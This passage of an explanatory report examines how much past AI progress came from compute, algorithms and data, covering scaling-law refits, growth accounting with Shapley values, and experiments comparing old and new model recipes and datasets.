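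The formula also minimises the cost of training but ignores the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users may prefer a small model that is cheap to run, even if training it well takes extra text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model used close to 100 times that ratio. Training on more text per parameter makes text run out sooner, and Epoch AI's projected date for this moves from 2028 to 2027 if developers use five times the ideal ratio.

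The formula does not cover post-training, where the value of data can be quite different. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied the stage in which a model learns from long worked solutions to problems. It found that, for the same number of training steps, going over a small set many times could work better than using more examples once. A shortage of web text is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of examples like these.

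Finally, loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments they did better on tests of science and common sense. But a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. The refit puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.03 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored almost 8 points higher on MMLU. It still did worse than Gopher in four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

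Sometimes the two measures even move in opposite directions. When Lovelace and colleagues doubled the compute and followed their own formula, perplexity improved, but the average error on 19 language tasks rose from 1.30 to 1.34. Commercial value is even harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it.

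## Estimates of how much each input contributed to past progress

Scaling laws hold the training method fixed, but methods have changed greatly over the past decade, so compute and text cannot account for all the progress. Researchers estimate how much each input contributed using an approach similar to one from economics.

### Growth accounting and its remainder

Economists use growth accounting to explain why a country's output rises. Suppose output grows 3% a year, while capital (machines and buildings) grows 3% and hours worked grow 0.75%. Economists usually weight each input by its share of national income. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for half a point. Economists call the remaining 1.5 points productivity growth.

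Nobody measures that remainder directly. Better technology raises it, but so do better-educated workers if the statistics count only hours worked, and errors in the data change it too. It also depends on the weights, and would be only 0.75 points if capital had a weight of two thirds and labour one third.

Algorithmic progress in AI is estimated as a remainder. Analysts collect models with known performance, compute, dataset size and release date. They estimate how much performance rises with compute and dataset size, and attribute the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. The remainder also includes improvements in data quality, which is why some researchers now prefer the term "software progress". Talent has no separate share in these estimates, because researchers' work is counted only through better algorithms and data.

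AI has no equivalent of national income to supply the weights for each input, so analysts have to estimate them, usually from the same models. Much of the disagreement about the results comes from these estimates.

### Effective compute and Shapley values

Researchers often express the remainder as if it were extra compute. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some baseline year. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

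*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, chips' computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms grows 3-fold. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to 10.

On a logarithmic scale, the factors add instead of multiplying, so the order in which the analyst counts them doesn't change their contributions. Better chips contribute 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, spending 0.40 and algorithms 0.48, which are 17%, 38% and 45% of the total.

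With most measures of performance, an input's estimated contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Accuracy on a test cannot exceed 100%, for example, so an improvement adds fewer points when the score is already high. Analysts therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They calculate what each input adds in every possible order (six orders for three inputs) and take the average.

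The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted to image-recognition results provides a worked example:

accuracy = σ(0.889 + 0.159 × years + 0.154 × ln compute) × σ(1.783 + 0.019 × years + 0.063 × ln data)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula counts years from 2012, and it counts compute and data as multiples of what AlexNet, a landmark network of that year, used. For a model like AlexNet it predicts an accuracy of 60.7%. With nine years of better algorithms and 10,000 times the compute, but no extra images, it predicts 85.6%. The gain of 24.9 points divides as follows:

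| Order of counting | Points credited to compute | Points credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 17.2 | 7.7 |
| Algorithms first | 5.8 | 19.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11.5 | 13.4 |

Compute gets 69% of the credit if the analyst counts it first and 23% if last. The Shapley value, which treats the inputs evenly by averaging over the possible orders, gives compute 46%. This figure is a convention for dividing a joint gain, not an estimate of what would have happened if compute had stayed at its 2012 level.

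### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted their formula to 124 models tested on ImageNet. They estimated training compute from each network's design and the number of images it processed, because few papers reported it. They took at most three models from any paper and left out later re-implementations of old networks, because these might have benefited from newer software.

They then calculated Shapley values for pairs of well-known models:

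| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | No increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

A comparison of AlexNet with ViT-H/14, a large transformer, suggests that roughly 45% of the progress between them came from algorithms, 45% from compute and 10% from data. Other pairs of models give quite different splits. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later, when developers trained on much larger image collections.

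The figures for data are the least certain. With only 124 models, the fitting procedure sometimes produced unrealistic values for the effect of data. Erdil and Besiroglu corrected this by assuming in advance that all the effects in the formula were probably small.

"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. At that rate, algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a slower rate. They retrained published networks until they matched AlexNet's accuracy, and found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

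Retraining avoids the problem of weights, but the result depends heavily on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves in less than one month. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but might need almost unlimited compute to match a recent record.

The contributions of algorithms and hardware are easier to measure in fields where people can run old and new programs on old and new computers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment of this kind on programs that find the best solution to a planning problem, such as scheduling deliveries. Over about 20 years, computers became 20 times faster, while better algorithms brought a ninefold speedup on one class of problem and a 50-fold speedup on another. Algorithms and hardware therefore contributed similar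 amounts in this field too.

### Language models up to 2023

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) applied the same approach to text. It collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had enough information to use, and measured performance by perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" extends the Chinchilla scaling law by making each parameter and each token more effective at a constant exponential rate over time. The paper tests about 90 versions of this formula by how well each predicts models left out of the fit. In its preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compute efficiency therefore grows about 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round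 to 3.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates, by extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023, that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold, so compute contributed 58% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. However, no two models in the dataset show an algorithmic gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. The paper estimates that the transformer, one of the largest innovations of the period, was worth about 7 times the compute.

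They also used Shapley values to estimate how much scale and algorithms each contributed to the predicted fall in perplexity from one model to a later one. Scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the fall and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The higher figures for scale come mostly from recent pairs of models. For example, scale accounted for 95% of the fall from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2, which came a year later.

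"Scale" here includes more text as well as larger models. Compute explains most of the progress, but the detailed results suggest that the amount of data also mattered. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, larger models account for 49% of the improvement, more text for 32%, and more efficient use of both for 19%.

That 32% is an unreliable estimate of data's share. The share attributed to more text ranges from zero to 46%, depending on the pair of models compared. Compute and data also rose together in most of these models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, later wrote in a post for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed another part of the breakdown, the split of efficiency gains between parameters and data. The estimated overall rate of progress was much more stable.

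### The best models and the rest

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted for lucky guesses. It divided the differences in score among training compute, progress shared by all developers, the efficiency of each developer, and a remainder specific to each model. As in the headline figures of Ho and colleagues, the measure of compute includes the effect of training on more text. The paper gives no separate share for that effect.

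Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explains 14%, and 47% remains unexplained. At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the year to September 2023, with GPT-4.5, the best in the final nine months. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, which is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, a scale without an upper limit:

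| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's efficiency | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

The contributions don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. The last figure is negative because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

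This comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute because its starting model, Llama 2 70B, was well behind the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. By Mertens and colleagues' figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the usual fivefold growth a year, frontier compute would have grown only about 13-fold in the 19 months between the two releases.

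Compute's share of the growth depends heavily on which increase in compute is used for the comparison. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period they studied. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 81% of the combined growth when the comparison uses a 5,000-fold increase in compute, and 56% when it uses a 13-fold increase.

The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and several other proprietary models are also outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models, and compute remained the main source of gains at the frontier. They left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these use to answer questions. Including them somewhat lowers the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress.

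The choice of weights also affects these results. In the full sample, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, it adds 0.47, while the effect of release date is slightly larger. Applying the study's conversion to those numbers gives shared progress of about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The estimate is imprecise because it uses so few models, but these models are the most relevant to the frontier.

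Efficiency made a large difference below the frontier. The compute used by the smallest model that scored at least 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. At any given time, some developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as the typical small developer. Within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

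Compute can account for a large share of progress at the frontier even when methods are rapidly becoming more efficient. A developer with a better method can match earlier performance for less money or use its full budget to reach a new level. The leading companies used their full budgets and also increased them, so their best models reflect both better methods and more compute.

### How fast software improves

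Any estimate of how much compute and software contributed depends on how fast software improved. The studies above mostly cover pretraining, and the text models they cover are mostly from before 2024. Later estimates tend to be higher, but their ranges are very wide.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed the problem that models soon reach the top score on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On this scale, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

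capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures the value of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average k across the three families was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

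The result is very sensitive to the slope, k. Llama 2 gives a slope of 0.20 and a gain of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a slope of 0.12 and a gain of about 20 times a year. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50 times a year. Frontier capability rose 0.55 points a year on the same scale, so by the central estimate better software would account for a little over half of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that software contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 points a year, which would be 18% to 91% of the improvement.

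A simpler method is to track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Few models set such records, so one unusual pair of models can distort the trend. In his Epoch AI post, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

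Ho estimated in 2026 that software progress across all stages of training is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The newsletter presents this as his personal view, not Epoch AI's. His estimate is higher than his earlier one of 3× because that one left out post-training, which has become much more important. There is too little public data on post-training compute to test this adjustment properly. Ho also has some doubts about the new figure, because it implies that training became about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though their designs are fairly similar.

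Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year. Its main source measures the compute needed to run models rather than train them, so the figure is not strictly comparable.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
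|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language model pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Language models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

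These estimates are not fully independent, because Ho worked on three of them and Tadepalli's pool includes estimates from the training studies. Their agreement that software improves several-fold a year is still meaningful, because the methods differ.

### Differences between developers

The most serious objection to the 2024 language-model study is that it assumes a model's efficiency depends only on its release date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers are better than others at any one date, and that a developer's skill may influence how much compute and data it uses.

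If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the statistical model credits data with gains that come from their methods. This gives data too much weight and makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. If skilled developers use less text to save money, the error goes the other way.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, setting true progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the size of datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

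Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated progress. The exponent for data in its scaling law is about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments where every run uses the same method. The study calculates the rate of progress by dividing the trend over time by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress appear nine times too fast.

Dividing the overall exponential growth rate by this factor of nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year. Ho called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper. Whitfill presents the figure only as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

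Such a large correction is hard to reconcile with more direct evidence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This comparison doesn't require estimating the weight on data. At 13% a year, the reduction over those seven years would have been little more than twofold. However, GPT-2's performance is very low by current standards, so this is weaker evidence about progress at the frontier.

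The later studies deal with part of Whitfill's objection. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured the value of compute within model families, so differences between developers could not distort it, but they had to rely on 12 models from one company. Mertens and colleagues allowed each developer its own level of efficiency and still found the 7.5-fold shared gain, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

That yearly figure may not describe a steady trend. Mertens and colleagues divided their data into three periods, and the entire shared gain came between the first and second. The 41-fold differences within companies also mean that controlling for the developer does not make all its models comparable. Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately.

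Most of these studies also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at the frontier. If those estimates are right, some of the gains credited to algorithms depended on developers also increasing compute. A Shapley value divides the credit for such gains but cannot be used to determine which input was responsible.

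Even without that complication, estimates of software progress are too uncertain to establish whether compute or software contributed more. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, software contributes 41% of the growth in effective compute. At Ho's central estimate of tenfold, it contributes 59%. His range of 2 to 50 gives shares from 30% to 71%.

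## How much measured algorithmic progress is better data

Analysts can hardly separate the effects of better algorithms and better data by studying published models, because developers usually change both from one model to the next. Researchers can separate them by training an old and a new design on the same text, or one design on old and new text. The two largest experiments of this kind seem to disagree. In one, most of the progress from 2012 to 2023 came from two changes in algorithms, while in the other, most of the progress from 2019 to 2025 came from data. Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of periods, tests and model sizes.

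### Replacing one part at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with ablations on a tiny modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one part for an older equivalent to see how much that part contributed. For each version of the model, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

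| Improvement | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to mark each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

The gains were small, and they overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures suggests that a modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but when the researchers reverted four parts together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one. They suspect that an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in older models, because it doesn't work as well with the newer parts.

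They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for text before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The transformer reached the target loss with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times expected from the separate gains.

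Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, a factor of 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to 76-fold and left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

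The missing factor could come from scale-dependent innovations, which save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They fitted a curve to the best losses of each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is compute and 1.9 is the estimated floor. The exponent α, which sets how steeply the loss falls, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore changed the slope a lot, while refinements to the transformer after 2017 barely changed it.

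An LSTM needs more compute than an early transformer to reach the same loss, and the small difference in slope between these curves makes the ratio grow with scale. If C is the transformer's compute, the ratio grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

Changing the balance between model size and text also helped more at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues' early advice was close to ideal for small runs, but it led developers of large models to use too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this mistake from the Chinchilla formula. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023 by their estimate, they got these results:

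| Source of the gain | Compute-efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two innovations account for 88% of measured algorithmic progress. One of them, the Chinchilla advice to train smaller models on more text, is partly about data.

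The total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objected that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave the total as 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the latest version. The two innovations accounted for most of the total in all the tests, so that conclusion is less uncertain than the total itself.

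The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and few did the same for LSTMs. The 3.7-fold gain depends on the 2022 Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain is about 2.4-fold.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the scale of compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together bring only about a 20-fold gain over the period, less than the roughly 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. A laboratory that never bought more chips would have seen little of the progress that larger laboratories made.

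The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget and invents nothing new. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Measured progress is zero if the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the advantage over it stays at a factor of 2.

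### Which innovations need large models

Before that study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had sorted well-known innovations by whether they need a lot of compute to be effective. It estimated the gain from each using published results, then tested five innovations on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

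| Innovation | Needs large compute? | Estimate from publications | Measured, 50M model | Measured, 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20–50× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | 7–11× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
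| Rotary encoding | No | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | No | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which saves little compute on short passages and a great deal on very long ones. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, so it mainly helps after training. FlashAttention leaves the arithmetic unchanged but moves less data between a chip's memories. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, an improvement that doesn't show up in a FLOP count.

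The pattern fits scale-dependence, but the test is weak because the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and because even layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which should help equally at every size, helped less in the larger model. The measurements are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention each ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, so by the paper's definition their figures should have been at least 1. The published estimates for the biggest innovations come from comparisons in which other things also changed.

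Mixture of experts may be another large scale-dependent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a 7-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰. In both studies, the advantage grows with compute. Using a factor of 7 instead of the 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed raises their total to about 12,000, roughly half of the original 22,000.

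Better data could explain some of the remaining gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and left data out of their total, but they judged from earlier comparisons that better data had contributed at most a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, that is 11% of a 22,000-fold gain.

### The argument for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Ho considers this the best argument for the view. Millidge could think of few recent algorithmic changes that had made a large difference, apart from new ways of training models by trial and reward. He argued that from 2022 to 2024 developers enlarged their models and improved their training text, while the core methods stayed much the same.

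Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributed almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people use to judge models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast numbers of artificial problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure text such as forum posts from 2008, but people don't test models on that ability.

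Millidge's later essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains how better text can replace compute. A model learns common patterns first and rare ones only with more capacity and training. Advanced mathematics is rare in a random sample of the web, so a model learns a lot about celebrity gossip and forum users' habits before it learns much mathematics. If developers fill the dataset with mathematics, a much smaller model can learn it. Mathematical text also isn't especially hard to predict, because it follows conventions, whereas a personal blog may be full of odd word choices and the names of strangers.

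The Qwen3 example doesn't isolate the quality of the text, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text, which took more compute. Millidge argued mainly from experience and proposed a cleaner test, in which researchers would train an older and a newer design, each on both older and newer data, with compute fixed. He expected the newer data to improve results much more than the newer design.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

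Patel and Han carried out a version of that test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published model recipe, which included the network design, the rule for adjusting the weights and the training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb.

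They trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset. All the models split text into tokens the same way and read passages of the same length. They also tuned the learning rate, because a poorly chosen one can easily distort the comparison.

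They compared the datasets using scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss, because some text is easier to predict. To calculate the compute-efficiency gain, they took the score that the 2019 version reached with a given compute budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer version matched it. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, compute efficiency improved 12.0-fold from newer data and 3.7-fold from newer model recipes between 2019 and 2025. Training on the newest dataset with about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP therefore matched training on the oldest with 10¹⁹ FLOP. The yearly gains were 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes.

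Patel and Han also found that the gains from better recipes and better data look nearly independent. They trained a model with each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and fitted a formula in which each score is an average plus a fixed amount for the recipe and another for the dataset. The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes random noise, since they trained each combination only once, and any effect of particular recipes suiting particular datasets.

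That independence holds for test scores but not for compute. If the gains multiplied, the newest recipe and dataset together would be 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. A recipe upgrade can add the same number of points with old or new data but match a smaller increase in compute with the new data, if scores there rise faster as compute increases.

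The overlap makes data's share depend on the order of counting. Assuming that each separate gain was measured against the 2019 version of the other input, the joint 15-fold gain divides like this:

| Order of counting | Data's share | Recipes' share |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 92% | 8% |
| Recipes first | 52% | 48% |
| Average (Shapley value) | 72% | 28% |

Data comes out ahead in either order, though by very different margins.

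The result mainly reflects the quality of the text and gives little evidence about the effect of its quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText can supply that many tokens without repeats. With 100 times the compute, the same ratio would require 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes over OpenWebText.

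The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a later dataset that draws on 22 sources, scored much worse than OpenWebText. It includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, which help little with the tests' simple questions in everyday English. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different figures. They also warn that choosing a different recipe or dataset for a given year could change the result, and that the uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars show.

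Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss on fixed text as fast as possible, have found larger gains from methods at a similar scale. Their records suggest that the compute needed for such a task fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, although some of their techniques work only at that model size. The 3.7-fold gain is therefore a fair estimate for published recipes but probably too low for what methods alone could achieve in small models.

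### Choosing text for the test

The Pile's low score illustrates that text can only be good for a particular purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this deliberately, ranking web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests. The researchers removed passages that overlapped with the actual test questions, then trained more than 500 models on the highest-ranked tenth of the pages and on other selections, with budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP.

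Their selection was 2.1 times as efficient as DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset, and 4.7 times as efficient as the pool of pages it came from. Some of this gain is specific to the targeted tests, and models trained this way were less capable outside them. But when the researchers matched pages to 39 different tests instead, the models still did as well as the baselines or better on the original ten. Selecting pages for a varied set of tests seems to yield text that is useful more broadly.

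The 4.7-fold gain involved no new network design and no new pages. A developer who looked only at test scores and training compute would have counted it as algorithmic progress.

### Filtering at larger scales

Patel and Han doubted that their result applies to frontier models. A small model has little capacity for anything but the most useful text, while a large one can train on poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less to train on. DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1% of the web archive Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A developer would have to go through it more than nine times to train on 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3's dataset.

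Earlier work had found that filtering helps less as compute grows in models that link images and text. According to *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a popular filter that kept a tenth of the image-text pairs helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large ones, when the model had trained on each pair about 32 times. The study of target tasks found the same trend in language models, even before any data was repeated. Keeping the top 3% of pages worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and by extrapolation, keeping the top 30% would work best at 10²³.

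Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. One kept only English, which left 28% of the text, and the strictest kept 2%. They trained models of many sizes on each version until more training stopped helping. Models with fewer than about 330 million parameters did better on filtered data, but larger models eventually did best on the unfiltered sample.

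With enough training, a model of 330 million parameters benefited even from extra web pages whose words were in random order. A scrambled sentence about Paris still shows that "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and estimated that the whole of Common Crawl would beat a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for frontier pretraining, and developers would reach it in about five years if compute grew fivefold a year. This is an even bolder extrapolation than the one for LSTMs, because the full archive is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample. It also assumes ordinary transformers and no artificial text. Even so, the benefit of filtering probably declines as models grow, though filtering should remain worthwhile at current budgets.

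### What better designs make possible

A second reason for doubt is that small experiments undervalue improvements in model design. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge argued that architecture research mainly aims to remove obstacles to making models larger, and that lower loss at a fixed size is often a side effect.

Network depth is one example. During training, the signal used to correct the weights passes back through every layer. If each layer shrinks the signal slightly, it disappears before it reaches the early layers, and if each layer enlarges it, it grows uncontrollably. Modern networks avoid this with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. Without them, adding more layers soon stops helping, however much compute the developer has.

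A later change, QK-norm, rescales some of the numbers that a transformer uses to compare tokens. In a small model it hardly affects the loss, so an ablation would show a gain of about 1x. In a large model these numbers can grow until training becomes unstable, which QK-norm helps prevent. Mixture of experts removes a different obstacle to scaling, the compute needed to use every parameter for every token. By Millidge's figures, the largest models that use it have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest that don't.

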